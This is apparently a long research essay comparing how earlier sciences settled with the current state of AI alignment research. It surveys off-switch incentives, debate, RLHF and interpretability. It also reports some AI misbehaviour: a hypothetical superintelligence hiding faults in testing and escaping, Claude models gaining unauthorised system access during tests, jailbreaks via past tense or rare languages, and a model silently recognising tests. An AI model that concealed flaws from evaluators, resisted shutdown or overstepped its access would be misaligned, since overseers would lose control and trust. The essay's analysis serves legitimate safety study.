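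By the time of the code, engineers also had thermodynamics and a science of materials to work with. ACHR News' *Boiler injuries increased in 2001* (2002) gives 12 deaths in the United States from boilers and other pressure vessels in 2001, compared with the 259 from boilers alone in 1880. It is hard to say how much of this fall was due to the code, because steel, welding, automatic controls and the spread of electric motors must also have contributed. There is more direct evidence for railways, where federal inspection sharply reduced locomotive defects through the 1920s, according to *Running out of steam* (2007).

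### Could developers make AI safe in the same way?

If boilers became safer through repeated repair, perhaps AI systems can too. Developers would release a system, notice what goes wrong, fix it and do the same with the next one. A theory could come later or not at all. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew a graph of opinions about how hard alignment is, with the steam engine near the easy end. His colleague Evan Hubinger uses "steam engine world" for the case where developers only have to "train away easily detectable behavioral issues". Hubinger thinks they could still fail in that world but doesn't expect them to.

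*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a 2026 forum post, argues that we would probably still die in that case. Its main example is the steam-powered vehicle that Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built in 1769. Cugnot left out brakes, which no earlier steam machine had needed, and he allegedly drove it into a wall. In the post's thought experiment, readers have to build such a vehicle when any mistake would kill them.

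In the post's main scenario, a company aligns a model slightly too weak to threaten everyone, then builds a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than any human. The old methods fail on the new system. A little more work would fix them, but the system hides its faults during testing, then escapes and kills everyone before the company can do that work. In another scenario, the company knows how to align the system but skips the work to beat a competitor.

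The post understates how bad a steam accident could be. It says the worst case is that the driver dies, but a British engineer told Parliament about a boiler explosion that brought down a bobbin factory and crushed eight children in the school playground next door. This doesn't weaken the argument much, because even a disaster as large as the explosion of the steamboat *Sultana* left plenty of people alive who could build better boilers.

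Commenters on the post made better objections. One read Olah's graph as measuring the total work required, not whether mistakes are survivable. Another pointed out that developers will train many smaller systems before a superintelligence, so they will have much more relevant experience than Cugnot. This commenter added that a new kind of failure may be possible at every step without being likely.

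Boilers provide some evidence on that last point. Engineers had about ninety years of experience with low-pressure steam when Trevithick and others roughly tripled the pressure. The new boilers still heated water over a fire, but the old ways of building and running them were no longer good enough. This is a better example for the post than Cugnot's brakes, because the change was only in degree. But steamboat engines also grew more powerful through the 1840s while explosions became rarer per person-mile. Their basic design had settled early, so a repair that worked on one boat usually worked on the next.

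The repair argument is therefore strongest for AI failures that are visible, limited and common, such as a chatbot inventing facts. Developers can probably reduce these without a general theory, as mechanics reduced explosions without understanding heat. But the mechanics had many failures to learn from. About 230 American steamboats blew up in the three decades after 1816, according to Invention & Technology. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody could learn from it.

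Developers would then have to rely on weaker systems and on tests before release. The hydrostatic test is an encouraging example because it exposed weak boilers before passengers were aboard. It worked because a boiler that held 150 pounds per square inch in a test would probably hold 100 on the river the next day. If an AI system behaved well only when it recognised a test, passing the test would not show that it would behave well after release.

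## What the cases share and how the counts depend on the rules

Across the seven sciences, the median time from founding to settling was 47 years, and the median strict count was one discarded framework. Some of the figures change a lot when the counting rules change.

| Field | Founding | Settling | Acceptance | Years to settling | Years to acceptance | Strict count | Loose count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
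| Combustion | 1697 | 1789 | about 1796 | 92 | 99 | 1 | 9 |
| Heat | about 1760 | 1850 | about 1860 | 90 | 100 | 2 | 5 |
| Heredity | 1868 | 1915 | about 1925 | 47 | 57 | 2 | 6 |
| Antibody formation | 1897 | 1957 | about 1967 | 60 | 70 | 2 | 6 |
| Superconductivity | 1911 | 1957 | about 1960 | 46 | 49 | 0 | 14 |
| Computability | 1928 | 1936 | by 1948 | 8 | at most 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Cryptography | 1949 | 1984 | by 1998 | 35 | at most 49 | 1 | 2 |
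| Median | | | | 47 | 57 | 1 | 6 |

Computability and cryptography had the two shortest waits, and researchers in both fields settled questions largely with definitions and proofs. In the five natural sciences, the median wait was 60 years and the median strict count was two, so the choice of fields alone can change both medians.

### Recounting under other rules

Most of the founding dates have a reasonable alternative. At the earliest, combustion could start with Becher's fatty earth in 1669, heat with Bacon in 1620, and heredity with writers on inherited traits around 1750. Antibodies could start with Behring and Kitasato's serum in 1890, computability with Hilbert's 1917 call for a study of decidability, and cryptography with Shannon's classified report of 1945. Combustion could also start later, with Stahl's 1723 textbook, as could heat, with Lavoisier's 1777 papers.

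When a field settled also depends on how much its theory must explain. Combustion settled later if its theory must explain explosions, and heat did if its theory must cover radiation. The same is true of heredity if its theory must include the structure of DNA, and of antibodies if theirs must include the source of antibody variety. Superconductivity is still unsettled if its theory must cover every known superconductor.

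| Years waited | Combustion | Heat | Heredity | Antibodies | Superconductivity | Computability | Cryptography | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main entries | 92 | 90 | 47 | 60 | 46 | 8 | 35 | 47 |
| Earlier founding dates | 120 | 230 | 165 | 67 | 46 | 19 | 39 | 67 |
| Later founding dates | 66 | 73 | 47 | 60 | 46 | 8 | 35 | 47 |
| Acceptance, not settling | 99 | 100 | 57 | 70 | 49 | 20 | 49 | 57 |
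| Wider domain | 237 | 140 | 85 | 79 | 115 or more | 8 | 35 | 85 |

The median wait is at least 47 years in every row, and each of the five natural sciences took at least 46. One could count superconductivity from 1926, when physicists had quantum mechanics to work with, and give cryptography no wait, because its modern theory merely extends Shannon's. Even with both changes and the later starts for combustion and heat, the median is still 47. Changing the rules can raise the median much more easily than lower it, because there is no obvious limit to how much one can require a theory to cover.

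The median strict count is stable too. If every doubtful case is resolved downwards, the counts are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, in the order of the table. If every doubtful case is resolved upwards, they are 1, 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 and 1. The median is one both times, and no field goes above three. The counts are low partly because of the rule, since a community needs years to adopt a framework, work through its problems and give it up, so a high strict count would take a very long time.

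The loose count depends on how hard people have looked. Superconductivity has the highest count, 14, partly because Schmalian and Sauer both searched for its failed theories. A similar search would probably find more in heredity.

Years per framework is the least reliable figure. The seven waits add up to 378 years, or one discarded framework every 47 years on the strict count and every 9 years on the loose count. A forecast that multiplies either rate by the number of frameworks still to come could be wrong by a factor of five because of the choice of count alone.

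The number of discarded frameworks is also a poor guide to how long a workable theory took. Combustion took the longest, with only one discarded framework. Superconductivity had none and took about as long as heredity, which had two.

### What came before each settling date

No single kind of advance came before every settling date. Some fields relied on new instruments and techniques. Chemists studying combustion learned to collect and weigh gases, Joule needed very fine thermometers to study heat, and geneticists needed microscopes that let them follow chromosomes. Logicians needed an exact definition of a mechanical method, and cryptographers needed one of security. But a clear definition did not always bring a quick result, since Black separated heat from temperature about ninety years before Clausius stated the theory that lasted.

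In three fields, an important experiment came before the full theory. Cavendish made water from hydrogen and oxygen, Joule measured the heat from his paddle-wheel, and two American groups compared isotopes of superconducting metals. In two other fields, the experiment came a year after the theory. Bridges published his work on exceptional flies in 1916, and Nossal and Lederberg tested single cells in 1958.

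Stories about decisive experiments also need checking. Bolinska and Martin retell a famous one from optics in *The Tragedy of the Canon*. In 1817 the French Academy of Sciences announced a prize for work on diffraction, the bending of light around edges, and Augustin-Jean Fresnel entered a wave theory. Siméon Denis Poisson, a judge who believed that light was made of particles, worked out that Fresnel's theory implied a bright spot in the middle of a round disc's shadow. This seemed absurd, but another judge tried the experiment and found the spot. The wave theory supposedly triumphed as a result.

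The philosopher John Worrall checked the sources and found this mostly wrong. Fresnel had only one competitor, a mediocre one. The judges who believed light was made of particles continued to believe it, and Fresnel impressed the committee most by how easily he explained diffraction at a straight edge, which was already well known.

Bolinska and Martin think a historical case is good evidence on a question only if its outcome depended on the factor the question is about. Their example is Arthur Eddington, whose 1919 eclipse observations supported Einstein. If Eddington would have announced the same result whatever his photographs showed, because he wanted to reconcile British and German scientists, we can't learn anything from the episode about how scientists weigh evidence.

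A table of waits is meant to show how hard the ideas were to find. Heredity and superconductivity are imperfect cases because other things also delayed them. Biologists made almost no use of Mendel's paper for 34 years, and dictatorship and war interrupted the work on superconductors. Someone forecasting another field might still want to include such delays, since that field will have its own, though of different lengths.

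### What the new theories kept

Several of the lasting theories kept useful results from the frameworks they replaced. Schurz and Votsis (2014), in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, show this for phlogiston by setting the two accounts of each reaction side by side. For a metal dissolving in acid, they are:

- Phlogiston theory: metal (calx + phlogiston) + acid → salt (calx + acid) + phlogiston, which escapes as inflammable air
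- Oxygen theory: metal + acid → salt + hydrogen

The phlogiston and oxygen theories disagree about which substances are compounds but predict the same products. Schurz and Votsis conclude that phlogiston does not exist but that *losing phlogiston* corresponds to something real, because the metal's atoms give up electrons to whatever they combine with. They make this claim only for such reactions and their reverse.

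*A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat* (Votsis and Schurz, 2012) credits the caloric theory with five successes and examines two of them. The first is its explanation of why things expand when heated. Kinetic theory explains this in the same steps, but with energy of motion instead of caloric, and pressure from the molecules instead of repulsion between caloric particles. The second, the explanation of latent heat, survived less completely. Black could say only that the caloric had combined with the water in a way that a thermometer did not register, whereas physicists now know that the energy goes into breaking the bonds between molecules.

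The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* reports Kyle Stanford's worry about hindsight. If historians use today's theory to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts made it successful, the two lists are almost certain to match. The philosopher Stathis Psillos replies that scientists sometimes identify the good parts independently. Einstein, for instance, knew where Newton's law of gravity had succeeded, and he insisted that his own theory reproduce the law as a special case.

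Stanford's objection is strong against the match between phlogiston and electrons but weak against Carnot's limit on engines. Thomson saw that the limit was worth keeping before he could reconcile it with Joule's experiments. So researchers can sometimes tell which results will outlast a framework, and it probably helps if they can check those results without assuming the framework is true.

### The pessimistic induction

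If so many successful theories turned out to be wrong, today's may well be wrong too. Philosophers call this argument the *pessimistic induction*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to a quarrel in Paris in the 1890s over whether science was bankrupt. Leo Tolstoy wrote in 1893 that later generations would surely see some of his century's science as his own saw medieval scholasticism. The physiologist Charles Richet replied with an example of a prediction that had underestimated science. In 1823 two scientists were almost certain that nobody would ever isolate the colouring matter of blood, but forty years later chemists had isolated haemoglobin. Henri Poincaré argued in 1900 that a theory's equations often survive after scientists abandon its picture of the world. Fresnel's equations for reflected light, for example, remained in use after physicists gave up the ether.

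The best-known modern version comes from the philosopher Larry Laudan. In 1981 he listed once-successful theories now considered false, including the crystal spheres thought to carry the planets, the four humours, phlogiston, caloric and the vibratory theory of heat. He guessed that for every highly successful past theory that still seems to describe real things, one could find half a dozen that do not. Magnus and Callender point out in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2004) that a ratio of six to one would give a successful theory a one-in-seven chance of being true.

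Nobody knows where the six came from. Even the length of the list is uncertain, because the encyclopedia prints 13 entries but calls them a dozen, and three of the 13 are kinds of ether that another reader might count as one.

A second problem is that the ratio depends on how many true theories there were to begin with. Suppose that true theories always succeed and that false ones succeed 5 per cent of the time. If 20 theories in 1,000 are true, 20 true theories and 49 false ones (5 per cent of 980) will succeed, so most successful theories will be false. If 500 are true, 500 true theories and 25 false ones will succeed. Success is equally good evidence of truth in both cases. A long list of successful but false theories may therefore mean only that early scientists had few true theories to choose from.

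People who make this argument also seldom say when today's theories will fall. Park (2021), in *The Unvirtuous Prediction of the Pessimistic Induction*, complains that they never do, so nobody can show that they were wrong, whereas astronomers say when the events they predict will happen. The philosopher W. H. Newton-Smith did suggest a limit of about 200 years. Lavoisier's theory is now 237 years old. Chemists have kept its account of burning but not its account of acids, so whether it has outlasted the limit depends on which parts one counts.

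### Random samples of theories

Laudan chose his examples because they were failures, so they cannot show how common failure is. Mizrahi, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, used random samples instead. He searched the Oxford dictionaries of physics and chemistry and a companion to the history of science for entries on theories and on the things theories suppose to exist, then drew 40 of the 1,046 entries at random. Scientists still accept 32 of these, have abandoned three (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis) and, by his reckoning, still debate five. In an earlier sample of 40 theories, 15 per cent were abandoned, or about one in seven, whereas Laudan would have expected six in seven.

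This improves on picking examples by hand, but the sample still has problems. A dictionary of physics mostly covers the physics that readers need now, so it probably contains few abandoned ideas. Brush had to search old textbooks to recover the wave theory of heat. The 32 accepted entries also include ions, counterions, ion pairs, radical ions and ion atmospheres, which a historian would hardly count as five separate theories. Mizrahi puts jumping genes among the debated entries, though Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize in 1983 for discovering them.

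Krauss, in *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts*, examined more than 750 major discoveries, including every one that won a Nobel Prize, and found that scientists had abandoned a still lower share, only 1 per cent. But prize committees usually wait until a discovery looks secure. Discoveries also differ from frameworks and can outlast them. Black's measurement of latent heat still stands, for example, although he was inclined to believe that heat was a fluid, an idea scientists have since abandoned.

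The share of science that fails is thus six-sevenths if one counts hand-picked theories, about a tenth if one counts dictionary entries, and 1 per cent if one counts major discoveries. Magnus and Callender doubt that there is any neutral way to count past theories, and ask "how many theories of Newtonian mechanics were there?" The strict and loose counts have the same weakness, but their rules are public, so a reader who disagrees with a rule can change it and see how the counts change.

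Dates are no easier to settle. In Mizrahi's text, phlogiston theory lasts from about 1703 to 1780 (77 years), but in his chart it lasts from 1669 to 1770 (101 years).

The age of the examples also matters. Ludwig Fahrbach, whose work the encyclopedia describes, estimates that the number of scientific papers doubles every 15 to 20 years, so Laudan's theories all date from the first 5 per cent of scientific work. Fahrbach infers that they are a poor guide to modern theories, few of which have been abandoned. Brad Wray replies that someone could have argued the same way in 1890 or 1950 and been wrong. The encyclopedia answers that scientists in 1890 had weaker evidence for their theories than scientists have now. That is a fair answer for well-tested theories, but it gives no reason for confidence in a field that has none. Six of the seven fields in the table had settled by 1957. At Fahrbach's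 rate of growth, scientists had by then done less than a tenth of their work to date.

Nobody drew the seven fields at random either. In *Historical Inductions*, Mizrahi accuses Stanford and the philosopher Peter Vickers of picking cases to suit their arguments. Bolinska and Martin add that philosophers collected their examples haphazardly, often for reasons unrelated to the question at hand. The most familiar examples in this debate, phlogiston and caloric, come from the two fields with the longest waits, combustion and heat. Without those fields, the waits are 8, 35, 46, 47 and 60 years. The median is then 46 years, so these two cases don't explain why it is high.

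Seven histories do not establish a law about sciences in general. *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* similarly argues that the poor record of published medical findings may justify pessimism about medical research, but that such local arguments cannot be combined to justify pessimism about all of science.

### Fields that have not settled

All seven fields in the table reached a workable theory, because a field without one has no settling date to enter. This is *survivorship bias*, the error of studying only the cases that succeeded. The table therefore cannot show how often fields reach a workable theory, and it probably understates how long the wait is.

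Counting only settled fields also makes recent fields look faster than they are. Cryptography, founded in 1949, could enter the table only if it settled by 2026, within 77 years. If it had needed 92 years, like combustion, it would settle in 2041 and be missing from the table. The waits get shorter down the table, but at least part of that trend may come from this cut-off.

The best-known unsettled question in physics is how to interpret quantum mechanics. Physicists had working equations by 1926, but they have disagreed since at least 1927 about what the equations describe. Niels Bohr held that it made no sense to ask what a particle is doing apart from how one measures it. Louis de Broglie proposed in 1927 that particles have definite positions and follow a guiding wave, and Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that every possible outcome of a measurement happens.

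However, quantum mechanics already counts as a workable theory, because physicists have used it since the 1920s to make very accurate predictions and design devices. Most of the rival interpretations give the same predictions, so a physicist can build a laser without choosing between them. The open question is mostly what the theory means, although a few proposals predict slightly different results, and an experiment could one day favour one of them.

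High-temperature superconductivity in the cuprates, unsettled after 40 years, is a better choice. Physicists know that a theory of it should explain why the electrons pair and predict which materials will superconduct and at what temperature. But this case grew out of a field already in the table, so it is not fully independent.

The modern science of consciousness qualifies too. Around 1990, Francis Crick and Christof Koch urged researchers to look for the brain activity that accompanies conscious experience. Several theories now compete. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its systems. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how far a system works as a whole that cannot be reduced to its separate parts. The theories disagree about which systems are conscious, and no experiment has led most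 specialists to accept one of them.

The 1990 start date is debatable, because Wilhelm Wundt was training people in his Leipzig laboratory to report on their own experiences from 1879. Counting from then would make the wait at least 147 years instead of at least 36. The case is unsettled on either date.

Adding cuprates and consciousness to the seven settled fields makes nine, so the median is the fifth-longest wait. If both were settled this year, after 40 and 36 years, the median would be 46 years. If both took more than 60 years, it would be 60. Also including the interpretation of quantum mechanics would widen the range to 46.5–75 years.

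Two or three extra cases therefore make only a moderate difference, but nobody knows how many should be added. Adding seven fields that each went more than 92 years without settling would push the median above 92. Some fields never settle. Phrenologists, who judged character from the shape of the skull, had societies and a journal in the nineteenth century, and astrologers have practiced for more than two thousand years. Krauss reports that scientists have never completely abandoned a major field, but a search that starts from major discoveries is unlikely to find fields that made none.

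## AI alignment: the frameworks so far

Alignment is unsettled, so any count of its frameworks is provisional. This count starts with Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). Yudkowsky had recently co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He proposed giving an AI one overriding goal, friendliness, and making all its other goals serve it. The AI would treat what its programmers told it about friendliness as evidence that might be wrong, so the programmers could still correct their mistakes.

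Alignment research could instead be dated from 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. It could also be dated from the mid-2010s, when a larger group of researchers formed, because hardly anyone worked on Yudkowsky's problem in 2001.

### Idealised agents

In 2004 Yudkowsky revised the goal, proposing that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. He called this *coherent extrapolated volition*. Nobody knew how to turn either proposal into a program, so researchers at MIRI moved to the more basic question of how an ideally rational agent would reason and make decisions.

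One problem in AI alignment was how to design an agent that lets people switch it off. Suppose an agent expects to get 10 units of whatever it values if it keeps working, and 4 if someone presses its off button. It will try to stop people pressing the button. If its designers raise the value of shutdown to 12, it will press the button itself. If they set both values to 10, the agent will be indifferent, but it will have no reason to keep the button working. Nate Soares and his colleagues analysed schemes like this in 2015 and found none that fully worked.

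The framework's best-known positive result came in 2016, when Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues described *logical induction*, a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. If the probabilities were prices for bets, no fast betting program could make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The procedure is far too slow to use in practice.

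MIRI closed its programme on this kind of theory in 2024, though some former members and small groups such as Dovetail continue the work. Halberstadt (2026) writes in *Why I support prosaic alignment* that theorists are still not close to a solution after years of work. Most of their models also describe agents with explicit goals, whereas today's developers train a network on huge amounts of text and then have to find out what it tends to do.

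### Learning values from behaviour

A machine might be able to learn human values by watching people, even if nobody can write those values down. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published methods for *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program observes behaviour and works out what goal would make it sensible. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues extended this to a game in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing what they are.

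They later applied the same approach to the off button. Suppose a robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth +6 or −4 to its user. Acting without asking is worth 1 on average (½ × 6 − ½ × 4). If the robot waits and the user stops the action only when it is bad, the average is 3 (½ × 6 + ½ × 0). Because the robot is unsure of its goal, it has a reason to leave the button alone. But the advantage disappears if the robot becomes certain, or if the user often makes the wrong choice.

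In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that a program cannot learn what people want from their behavior alone, even if it prefers the simplest explanation. Someone who loses at chess may want to win and play badly, or may want to lose and play perfectly, and both explanations fit every move. The program therefore needs some assumptions about how people make mistakes before it can learn what they want.

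Few developers now try to work out a person's values from behaviour alone. Developers kept the idea of learning a goal from human data, but made the task easier by asking people direct questions.

### Training from feedback and written principles

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip. They showed a person pairs of short clips and asked which looked more like one. About 900 answers were enough, and giving them took less than an hour. From the answers, a second network called a *reward model* learned to score the robot's movements, and the robot learned to get high scores. If the model gives clips A and B the scores *r*A and *r*B, it predicts that the person will prefer A with probability

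1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*A − *r*B))

A clip that scores one point more than another should therefore win 73 per cent of the time.

OpenAI applied the method to language models and reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Later that year Anthropic replaced many of the human judgements with a written list of principles, which a model used to criticise and compare its own answers.

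This approach belongs to what Christiano named *prosaic alignment*. He argued in 2016 that developers might build very capable AI without discovering anything new about the nature of intelligence, so researchers should learn to align the kind of systems they already had. *"Prosaic AI alignment": 10 years later* (Morgan S, 2026) describes this as more or less the standard way of thinking in the field. Anthropic still trains its Claude models to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", according to its *Alignment* page.

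The results are good enough that people disagree about how to judge them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. Some failures have already been serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests that were deliberately run without the models' usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

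In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) criticise the whole practice of correcting a model's behaviour after its main training. They cite studies in which people got round a model's safety training by asking for harmful information in the past tense or in a less common language. In another example, OpenAI's image generator drew mostly white men when users asked for a CEO. The company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests, which changed the pictures but left the bias in the model.

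### Overseeing stronger systems with weaker ones

Feedback helps only if the people giving it can tell good work from bad. Judging the work gets harder as AI systems take on tasks that few people can check, so researchers have looked for ways to let a weak judge supervise a strong system.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judge decides who won. Suppose one system presents a calculation with a million steps and the other claims the result is wrong. They compare their figures at the halfway point. If the figures agree, the mistake is in the second half, and if not, it is in the first. After 20 rounds, only one step is left in dispute, and the judge can check it. In theory, with perfect debaters, a judge can settle a class of problems thought to be much larger than the class whose answers the judge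 could verify alone.

Early results with real, imperfect debaters were encouraging. In 2024 Akbir Khan and his colleagues asked people questions about stories they were not allowed to read. The participants answered 60 per cent correctly without help and 88 per cent after following a debate between two AI systems that had read the story.

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. With the best method, GPT-4 performed about as well on language tasks as GPT-3.5. It had not simply copied the weaker model's mistakes, but it did worse than it would have with correct answers. The method worked much less well when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer.

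Researchers are still developing this framework. Its main weakness is that the supervisor may also be an AI. A paper under review at the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed publication, notes that having AI agents review one another's actions raises the alignment problem again.

### Explaining what happens inside networks

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out how a trained network produces its answers. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, connected by adjustable numbers called weights. The researchers look for *features*, properties of the input that the network detects, such as a car wheel in a photograph.

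People often call this work pre-paradigmatic too. Sharkey (2025) disagrees in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, because the field took almost all its concepts and methods from neuroscience and from earlier research on artificial networks. For example, interpretability researchers search for the images that make an artificial neuron respond most strongly, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with living neurons in 1959. Within this inherited paradigm, Sharkey identifies two smaller ones, which he calls "waves".

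In the first wave, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers mostly tried to show that networks contain understandable structure. They found many neurons with a recognisable function, but others each responded to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Sharkey treats these *polysemantic* neurons as the anomaly that caused the first crisis. Neuroscientists had known about similar cells since perhaps 1998.

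The second wave began in 2022 with the idea of *superposition*, that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. Researchers then trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to separate the features. This work produced new anomalies. Nobody could give a satisfactory definition of a feature. A small autoencoder missed some features, while a larger one split others into pieces, so the features they found could not be basic units. Results on practical tasks were mixed. Sharkey thinks a second crisis began in 2025.

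Sharkey suggests that a third wave might come from splitting up a network's weights instead of its activity. The parts should add up exactly to the original weights, and the network should use as few and as simple parts as possible on any given input. A "feature" would then be whatever property of the input activates one of these parts. He stresses that the method was not yet reliable enough, or usable on large enough networks, to show that it works.

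In a comment on Sharkey's post, TsviBT asked what word people should use instead for a field with "no remotely satisfactory paradigm" for the parts that matter most. This is a strong objection, because Sharkey himself says neuroscientists have made rather little progress with the paradigm he describes. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) likewise argues that researchers still lack a clear account of what a network's computation consists of. A paradigm can, like phlogiston, give researchers plenty of puzzles without leading to a workable theory.

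### A possible return to neurons

The second wave may also have started from a mistake. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, which he helped find. In a well-known image network, a car feature appeared to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. He and Chris Olah thought later neurons would recover the car from that combination, but he now reports that none do. When he retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its design, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none.

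In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) support this with tests on a language model. They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activity they examined, and the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9 per cent. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could judge with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, when the alternatives were random text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled.

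The evidence is mixed. Tigges and colleagues took their figures on weak activity from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per piece of text as the smallest, so explaining one of its answers could take much longer even if every neuron is readable. In their *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap also report that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained to do so. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position, in which a language model compresses features in the channel that carries information between layers but not in the neurons.

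If Cammarata is right, interpretability researchers are returning to an idea they had dropped, as immunologists returned to part of Ehrlich's theory. It is too early to tell, since most of this work is less than two months old.

### From full explanation to practical use

Two of the largest interpretability teams have set aside the goal of full explanation. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". When Anthropic studied whether a Claude model detected that it was being tested, a simple method of adjusting the model's activations had worked better than complex ones. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, gave this as one reason for the change in a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

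Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. According to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team used to aim for a complete understanding of networks by breaking them into parts, but now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss signs of trouble. The team also has real misbehaviour to investigate.

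One newer tool doesn't require a theory of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe a network's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Both models score higher when the reconstruction is more accurate. The researchers used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

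In Kuhn's terms, the two teams have responded to a crisis by leaving the hardest problem for later. This may well be sensible, since mechanics made boilers safer without a theory of heat, but it makes the teams less likely to produce a complete account of how networks work any time soon.

### Alchemy, science or engineering

Yudkowsky and Soares think the whole field is at a much earlier stage than Sharkey's argument suggests. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a chapter on alignment called "An Alchemy, Not a Science". On the book's website, they argue that having half a dozen plans for surviving superintelligence doesn't mean at least one should work, because half a dozen alchemists in the year 1100 could have offered plans for turning lead into gold, and all of them would have failed. They write that experts in a mature field would have theories about how an AI's thinking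 changes as it gets smarter, and would know what to monitor and how to interpret the readings.

They illustrate the point with the *Titan*, a submersible with strain sensors fitted to its hull. After a loud bang on a dive in July 2022, the readings changed permanently. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency, and in June 2023 the hull imploded and killed everyone aboard. But the company's director of marine operations had warned in 2018 that repeated dives could damage the hull, and the company fired him. The *Titan* is therefore better evidence that companies ignore experts than that the experts lacked a theory.

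The alchemy comparison has a similar limit. Alchemists never made gold, but they learned to distil liquids and prepare strong acids, and chemists kept using both techniques. Training from feedback could likewise be useful even if the ideas behind it turn out to be wrong. The comparison is most convincing for plans that depend on how a superintelligence would behave, because nobody has observed one.

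Adam Shai, commenting on Sharkey's post, suspected that the dispute over Kuhn's terms was only about words, and asked what a typical researcher should do differently if the field has a poor paradigm instead of none. Sharkey replied that he was not sure the answer affects what anyone should do. He also allows that interpretability could count as pre-paradigmatic if one sees it as a branch of machine learning rather than neuroscience. For a forecast, the label matters less than whether anyone has a workable theory, and nobody in this dispute says that alignment has one.

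A third group treats alignment as engineering, in which people can improve methods on working systems without waiting for a theory. Halberstadt points out that an AI aligned only with such prosaic methods proved the Riemann hypothesis without doing much harm, but he doesn't expect them to work on a superintelligence that has improved itself. In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (2026), he also sets out the case against these methods, which is that if a company can't sell a model until it behaves well, better prosaic methods may only help the company release more powerful systems sooner.

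Biderman and colleagues use aviation to argue that engineers eventually need theory. Early aircraft builders adjusted wings by trial and error. The Wright brothers did better by measuring lift and drag in a wind tunnel, but aircraft engineering became predictable only after physicists developed modern aerodynamics. The history also partly supports the engineers, since the Wrights flew before the theory was complete.

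### What a workable theory would have to do

Biderman and colleagues propose a test for a science of AI that is close to this report's definition of a workable theory. Researchers should be able to predict a model's properties from how it is trained, intervene when training goes wrong, and finally design training that reliably produces the properties they want. So far they can use a model's size and the computing power used in training to estimate accurately its overall error in predicting text. They can't yet make such accurate predictions about most of the behaviour that matters to safety.

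Alignment researchers also have to show that something will *not* happen. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) compares this with commercial aviation, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie does not propose a figure for AI, because nobody has the accident records needed to calculate one.

Testing alone could not establish very low rates of failure. If a system fails with probability *p* on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tasks is about *e*^(−*np*). This falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million tasks would therefore take about three million tasks without a failure. Even that would prove little if the system could recognise the tests. A workable theory would have to give some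 other reason to expect good behaviour, just as Carnot's principle lets engineers reject an impossible engine without building it.

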